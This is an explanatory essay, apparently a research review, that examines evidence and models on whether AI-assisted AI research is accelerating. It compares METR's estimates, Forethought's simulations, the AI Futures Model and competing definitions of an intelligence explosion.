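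*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a fairly dull explanation for the break in the loss. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then released two years of ordinary human research at once, on far more computing power. On this account, the underlying rate of progress lies between the old slope and the new one. If the new slope held until November, the fitted lines fell by about 0.19 in four years, or a little under 0.05 a year. So if gw is right, the slope should drop to about a third of its 2026 value once the backlog is used up, which would still be twice the old slope. gw presents this as the null hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to know that it happened.

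### AI's share of the work

Laboratories also report how much of their work AI does. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from the low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, and Alphabet says AI generates half of the new code at Google. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision was much lower, at 26% in August. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

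Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much smaller the gain might be. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the other half, then in a standard economic model output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa found that the result hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes than the model assumes.

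But some of the extra code does the same work in more lines. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The right-hand column of the table assumes that code for the same function has become 1.83 times as long, which is Kwa's rough central figure. The last row uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that research progress rises with about the 0.55 power of researchers' speed. The exponent is below 1 because experiments also need chips.

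| Compared with working without AI | All code counted equally | Allowing for longer code |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 times | 8 times |
| Code by function | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Researcher's output | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Research progress | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, which would further lower the figures in the last three rows. Any help AI gives with planning or analysis would raise the figures in the last two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, but the direction of the correction is clear enough.

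Cotra worked backwards from METR's doubling. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If labour and chips matter equally in software research, labour has to speed up by about the square of that. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's part in the speed-up, Cotra estimated that labour had sped up 4 to 9 times. Cotra then put the figure at about 10 times by now, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported 12 times.

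Those reports are weak support because they come from the people whose estimates are in doubt. Kwa's figure for the spring was under 3, so either AI became much more useful within a few months or a good part of the speed-up has another cause.

### Three futures after one doubling

Cotra's point about easy ideas strongly affects the shape of growth. Suppose that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and that λ and β in Jones's law are both 0.5. If AI then quadruples research effort overnight, the growth rate of software efficiency doubles. Its later growth rate depends on how fast effort grows after the jump.

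If effort goes back to tripling every year, the speed-up is temporary. To hold the doubled pace, effort has to grow ninefold a year. If effort grows faster than that, progress keeps accelerating. The last row of the table assumes that the pace doubles again every year.

| | Pace at first | After 1 year | After 2 years | Progress in the first year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary spurt | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
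| Single step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuing acceleration | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.9 |

A spurt, a single step and continuing acceleration all start with the same doubling of the slope, and a year may not be enough to tell the first two apart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads a slope of 29 points a year from METR's graph of AECI, so the slope before the doubling was about 15. After a year, the index would be up by 25 points with a spurt, 30 with a single step and 43 with continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the 5-point gap between the spurt and the step.

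The best argument for a single step comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in which the pseudonymous blogger compares the laboratories one by one and points out that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Perhaps Anthropic's speed-up came from the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year later.

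This is hard to reconcile with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, but METR's reasons for that view are redacted. If the single-step account is right, Anthropic's line will stay straight from here, and the trend in OpenAI's capability scores won't bend upward again without a new technique.

A spurt could have several causes. In the spring, Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's high scores: a fluke or some catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make further tasks easy, and much more productive researchers. Todd thought the first two were the most likely. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant AI help. Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases would also land above the trend.

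Later models did stay high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone are still consistent with one jump at Mythos and no other change, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. On that fit, progress still accelerated, but by less than a factor of 1.9.

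Continuing acceleration has the least direct support so far, because it requires at least two increases in slope and Anthropic's data show only one. The proposed mechanism is that better models should add more research labour. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, which is some evidence that acceleration could continue, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. If this account is right, the slope for models released in 2027 should be clearly steeper than 29 points a year, and the gains in research labour should still be growing.

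### Chips, staff and money

Even a lasting acceleration might not be self-sustaining, because it might not continue if computing power and staff stopped growing. METR compared two periods at Anthropic and found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration between them. But Anthropic's computing power was growing quickly in both periods, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without that growth.

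A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still amplify growth from outside. Suppose that the loop has half the strength it needs. New staff and chips bring 1% of progress, the better AI that results brings another 0.5%, that brings 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, a loop of strength *s*, where 1 is the threshold, multiplies the outside contribution by 1/(1 − *s*):

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
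|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | no steady pace |

So we would expect a loop at half strength to produce a lasting doubling. If only software sped up, by Cotra's factor of 2.5 to 3, the loop's strength would be 0.6 to 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% more research effort per ECI point implied a strength of 0.56, which would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. With a loop this weak, the doubled pace would fade if the company stopped adding chips and people. But a loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling as it accelerated, so we can't tell from METR's result whether the loop is above the threshold.

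Some outside inputs may have sped up as well. Todd found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Revenue pays for researchers and for chips to run experiments, and figures for training compute include neither.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, nonetheless takes METR's finding as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up a lot, at least one link in the loop must be stronger than he had thought: the labour AI adds per ECI point, the effect of labour on research, or the effect of research on capability. The finding also counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps unless the supply of chips grows faster too. It doesn't test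 the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. It also doesn't show how much progress depends on methods that work only in ever larger training runs. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

### Why no short series can prove a singularity

Suppose that future data do show a growth rate that keeps rising, as in the example from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* of growth by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, growth in month *m* is 10 × *m* percent:

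| Month | Growth in that month | Level (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.72 |
| 12 | 120% | 310 |
| 24 | 240% | 81 million |
| 36 | 360% | 1.5 quadrillion |

This growth is super-exponential, but the measure never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of months pass before any date.

If the middle figure were 15% instead of 20%, a difference of only five percentage points in a single month, the forecast would change from no singularity to one a month after the last measurement. Under a power law with an exponent above 1, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by the same amount every month and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. The reciprocals of 10%, 15% and 30% are 10, 6.7 and 3.3, so if the figures are treated as growth rates at three moments a month apart, the reciprocal reaches zero one month later and the fitted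 curve becomes infinite.

A rising power law always fits when there are only two growth rates. METR's earlier period is centred on December 2024 and its later one on about April 2026, about 15.5 months apart. If the growth rate really doubled between those dates and followed a power law, it would become infinite after another 15.5 months, in July 2027. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the speed-up.

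| Estimated speed-up | Date of infinity under a power law |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | early 2039 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | mid-2029 |
| 1.9 (main AECI estimate) | September 2027 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | December 2026 |

These dates are unreliable as forecasts, as the last one shows. The same two growth rates also fit a single jump in the growth rate, or a growth rate that rises by a fixed amount each year, and neither reaches infinity at any finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* remarks that the assumed form of the usual growth equations largely determines their results.

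More data would narrow the choice without removing it. Take any smooth curve through the levels at months 0, 1, 2 and 3 in Ord's example, and add this term:

*t*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) / (1,000 × (12 − *t*))

The term is zero at all four measured points and never more than about 0.0001 between them. At month 11 it adds 8 to a level of about 141, and at month 12 it is infinite. A similar term can be constructed for any finite number of measurements. Likewise, a curve that has followed a hyperbola perfectly so far can still flatten later.

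Nobody would propose that formula for AI progress, because no known mechanism would produce it, but the measurements alone don't rule it out. A claim about infinity therefore has to be based on knowledge of how the loop works, especially whether its cycles can keep getting shorter.

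## Turning the growth law into a claim about takeoff

A forecaster can use a growth exponent to work out whether progress will speed up, but estimating how much will happen in a year also requires a starting speed (how much faster research goes once AI takes it over) and a ceiling (how much improvement is possible before progress stops). The forecaster must also decide what to hold fixed. Many models hold the supply of chips fixed, and some assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

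### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden put numbers on all of these in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when AI replaces every researcher at a company and supplies 900 times as much thinking for each one. From then on, the company gets no new chips and only its software improves. Three main inputs vary from run to run:

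- At first, software improves 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to software research, *r*, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.
- Software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its ceiling.

The starting speed is based largely on researchers' guesses about a laboratory that doesn't exist yet. Five researchers put the overall speed-up at between 2 and 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which Forethought converts to 10 for software alone. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers came to 28 times. Another estimate, 21 times, is based on researchers' guess that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the chips. A median of 8 is conservative compared with these figures, none of which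 has been observed.

The ceiling is even less certain. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to do all the research takes about 10^28 calculations to train, roughly 10,000 times as many as a human needs to learn. Software could therefore improve 10,000-fold just by learning as efficiently as people do. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate of how much further it could improve involves a fair amount of guesswork.

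The simulation advances one doubling of software efficiency at a time. Each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *p* measures how much extra parallel labour helps. After every doubling, *r* falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Even if *r* starts above the threshold of 1, it therefore falls below 1 by the time software efficiency reaches the ceiling.

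The table shows three runs that differ only in their starting value of *r*. In all three, automation shortens software's doubling time from three months to 11 days, *p* is 0.3 (an illustrative value), and the ceiling is about ten billion times the starting level, or 33 doublings away.

| *r* at the start | Doublings in the first year | Shortest doubling time | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
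| 0.4 | 7 | 11 days | Slows at once, and is below the old pace from about month six |
| 1.2 | 22 | 10 days | Speeds up for two months, then slows |
| 3.6 | 33 | Less than a day | Reaches the ceiling in just over three months |

In the middle run, the pace rises by only about an eighth before it starts to fall, because *r* drops below 1 after six doublings. Almost all of the first year's progress comes from the initial eightfold jump. A much higher *r* gives a very different result.

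Converting these doublings into years of progress is awkward because Forethought defines a year of progress in two inconsistent ways. In its simulation, it assumes that software alone was improving 16-fold a year, but in its discussion, it counts a tenfold gain from software and chips combined as a year of progress.

### How much of the result comes from the starting speed

Forethought's main result is an estimate of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years' worth will, where a year of progress means overall progress at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so software alone would need six years' worth of improvement to produce three years of overall progress.

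A calculation shows how much of this depends on feedback. If software kept its starting pace indefinitely, a sixfold speed-up would be enough to fit three years of progress into one. Forethought spreads its probability evenly over the four doublings from 2 to 32, which gives a 60% chance of a speed-up of at least sixfold. The table repeats the calculation for Forethought's other results.

| Progress | Period | Forethought's probability | Probability if the starting pace never changed |
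|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | about 20% | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

The one-year probabilities are almost what they would be if progress never accelerated or slowed down, presumably because the runs that speed up roughly offset the ones that fade. Doubting that AI progress will accelerate is therefore a weaker reason to reject the 60% probability of three years of progress in one than doubting the initial jump. Feedback makes much more difference to the four-month probabilities. Forethought also gives about 60% for acceleration, but the match is a coincidence, and many runs do one without the other.

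Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers, but they think progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as before, and might be ten times as fast. They rule out thirty times as fast without a major new paradigm, because fitting thirty years of progress into one would require software to become 10^30 times as efficient.

### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

Holding chips fixed makes sense for the first months of a takeoff, since new chip factories take years to build. Over a longer period, more hardware might strengthen a software loop that is too weak by itself. In an earlier study, Forethought distinguished three types of explosion by how much of the supply chain AI automates. It measured the room for growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

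| Type of explosion | Work that AI automates | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 50% | 10^12 |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | about 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | All of that, plus building and running chip factories | about 90% | 10^23 using energy captured on Earth |

These percentages leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They are highest for full-stack automation because machines would then build more machines. That makes faster-than-exponential growth much easier, as Christiano had pointed out to Roth. But a full-stack explosion also has the longest delays. Someone can be 90% confident of an eventual explosion and still doubt that anything dramatic will happen within a year of automating AI research.

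In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows down. Later, AI-designed chips or automated factories start a second acceleration. During the slowdown, people might reasonably conclude that the sceptics had been right. The type of explosion also affects who would hold power. Forethought expects a software explosion to favour the few owners of leading algorithms and chips, most likely in the United States, and a full-stack explosion to give a larger role to countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

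*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models the whole economy. In the model, AI workers produce goods, do research and help design hardware, and companies reinvest the extra output in more chips. Whether growth explodes depends on labour's share of the economy today, how quickly returns to research diminish, and what share of tasks AI has taken over in each sector.

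If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating only 13% would make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly than returns elsewhere.

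In one illustrative run, AI does all software research but only a small fraction of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is therefore the main driver, and the other sectors contribute through better hardware and reinvested output.

The 13% applies to every sector, including factories and building sites, so the world has not necessarily passed it even though AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026. The model also assumes that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. Under this assumption, if AI does 13% of a sector's tasks and the supply of AI labour then grows a million-fold, the sector's tasks together yield about six times as much. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5, they yield at most 15% more.

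Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but the six-year run leaves them out. They show that automating new tasks quickly enough could offset the drag, and they point out that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity. The six-year run is therefore good evidence that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal, but it isn't a reliable guide to timing.

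### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) emphasizes the quality of research more than the number of researchers. It has three stages. First, AI automates all of a company's coding. Next, it catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments. Finally, the company no longer needs human researchers, and AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The supply of chips can keep growing throughout.

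The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. It is the same comparison as between λ and β in the economists' law, with better judgment in place of more labour. Better coding can't keep progress accelerating for long in this model, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. Some runs take only months to get from the best human researchers to superintelligence, while others stall until the company gets more chips.

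In December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding and a 43% chance within three years, using inputs from the forecaster Eli Lifland. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware and the wider economy.

The dates were less stable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model's reliance on time horizons. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness and added two other ways to estimate the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

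The forecasts changed again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI.

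Two of their methods give similar dates for different reasons. One extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, which gives July or September 2027 without any further acceleration. The other keeps only the model's runs that match the observed 1.7, and half of these reach the milestone by February 2027. The straight line is better support for a date in 2027, because the selected runs come from a model whose prediction had just been far off, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why. Both methods depend on METR's uncertain guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since the straight line assumes no further acceleration, it can't be used to predict how fast progress would be after 2027.

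### The case for a fast takeoff

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI could match the best experts in every field as early as 2027. He did not expect superintelligence by 2030 until the autumn of 2026, when he changed his mind partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

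Patel accepts that AI is still much better at solving well-defined mathematical problems than at inventing new theories, but he argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and often value a proof for the ideas that come with it. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and don't need to know why a method works. Persistent search through known ideas could therefore go much further in AI research than in mathematics.

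Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He says the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks it could have been invented two years earlier, because researchers already saw its central mechanism as a promising way to train models in parallel. An AI that tirelessly tried combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner. But the example relies on hindsight. Researchers in 2015 would also have had to pick this combination out of many others and use scarce computing power to test it. The case for a fast takeoff therefore still depends on how much computing power AI needs to recognise a good idea.

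GovAI bases its case on the number of AI researchers that companies could run, and defines an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. It worries that a modest lead could become decisive at that speed, and that even the prospect of this could provoke an international conflict. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper with others, so people at leading companies share the concern. The paper proposes, among other measures, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, which would apply whether or not that growth was accelerating.

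### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is already improving AI but expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff. His *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) describes three kinds. AI is good at optimising one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. Each additional agent helps less, because agents tend to propose similar solutions and compete for the attention of a few people with good judgment. And company leaders will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

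Lambert illustrates the second kind with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If part of a job can't be divided among workers, that part limits how much the whole job can speed up. Suppose all but 10% of AI research can be divided among agents. Then 40 agents make research about 8 times as fast, 400 make it 9.8 times as fast, and 10,000 make it just under 10 times as fast.

This is a good argument against progress that keeps accelerating as companies add agents, but a weaker one against a large speed-up, because the limit in this example is tenfold. Lambert can conclude that the speed-up will be small only if the indivisible part of the work is large and stays large as AI improves. If it were half of the work, the limit would be twofold. But Patel and the AI Futures Project expect AI to acquire the judgment that makes human researchers a bottleneck.

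Lambert's view had not changed much by October. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". He therefore accepts that research will speed up, and his doubts are mainly about whether AI will discover new kinds of model.

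### Danger at a constant speed

A tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if it never led to further acceleration. Besides the strain on safety research and public understanding, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists dangers from larger jumps between models and wider gaps between rivals. A company that released a model every year would make a decade's progress between releases, so people would lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. A rival six months behind would trail by five years' worth of progress at the old pace, which could make the race winner-take-all.

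Much of the danger comes from AI research moving faster than the things that need to keep up with it. If AI also made safety research ten times as fast, safety research would keep up, but legislatures and courts would probably still take about as long as they do now.

### Four cases under the same definitions

Whether AI progress counts as "runaway" depends on the definition, as four cases with invented numbers show. In each case, AI does the research while staff and chips stay fixed. Progress is measured in years at the old pace, counting a tenfold gain in effective compute as one year.

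| Case | Pace at the start | What happens next | Progress in the first year | Progress in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exponential | 0.5 | The pace stays constant | 0.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Constant tenfold speed-up | 10 | The pace stays constant | 10 years | 50 years |
| Fading loop | 8 | The pace falls below the old one during the fourth year | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| Short burst | 2 | The pace rises to 3.2 in five months, then progress stops at a ceiling | 1 year | 1 year |

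The growth exponent *q* is 1 in the first two cases, 0.9 in the fading loop and 1.2 in the burst. The next table shows whether each case meets the definitions that researchers and companies use.

| Definition of "runaway" | Slow exponential | Constant tenfold | Fading loop | Short burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The growth rate rises while outside inputs stay fixed | No | No | No | Yes, for five months |
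| Capability becomes infinite by a fixed date | No | No | No | No |
| Several years of progress fit into one | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Progress is five times as fast for several months | No | Yes | Yes, for about four months | No |
| Capability eventually passes any given level, if the pattern continues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The burst is the only case with self-sustaining acceleration, but it produces the least progress. Without the ceiling, its progress would become infinite in month 13. The fading loop is below the threshold from the first day, but it still produces four and a half years of progress in one year. A government that waited for proof of acceleration would miss both the fading loop and the constant tenfold speed-up, the two cases most likely to overwhelm it.

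Anthropic's threshold mixes speed and shape, so it gives an odd result for the constant tenfold speed-up. A company that had settled at ten times the old pace would be far past the required doubling but would no longer meet the condition that even greater acceleration looks likely, although it would probably have met it on the way up. (It could still meet the policy's separate test for autonomy.)

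Which definitions the burst meets depends on where the ceiling is. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than a tenfold gain in algorithms, which is roughly the size of the burst in the table. If the ceiling allowed a thousandfold gain, as in Forethought's bumpy scenario, the same growth law would produce three years of progress in less than ten months, and the burst would also meet the definition based on years of progress.

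### Which disputes are about words

Two people who both expect the constant tenfold case can still disagree about whether it is an intelligence explosion, because they may define the term differently. It meets GovAI's definition, since a year's progress would take about five weeks, but not Cunningham and colleagues' definition, because capability never becomes infinite. Similarly, someone interested in speed would call the fading loop an explosion, while someone interested in feedback would call it a fizzle.

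Naming the quantity being measured may also resolve part of the dispute over Lambert's forecast. Lambert predicts in Interconnects that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, but doesn't say which quantity. A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index would mean exponential growth in effective compute. If Lambert meant the index, the forecast would fit the constant tenfold case, in which the line is straight but much steeper.

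Agreeing on the definition doesn't settle the factual disagreements. Lambert expects human judgment and limited computing power to keep the speed-up modest, while Forethought's median estimate is an eightfold jump in software progress. Erdil and Barnett think the ceiling is much closer than Davidson and Houlden do. Patel thinks tirelessly searching through known ideas will be enough for rapid progress, but Lambert thinks new kinds of AI will require something more. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, though he finds one credible.

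Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have a clear factual disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even the lower probability is high enough for society to need a plan.
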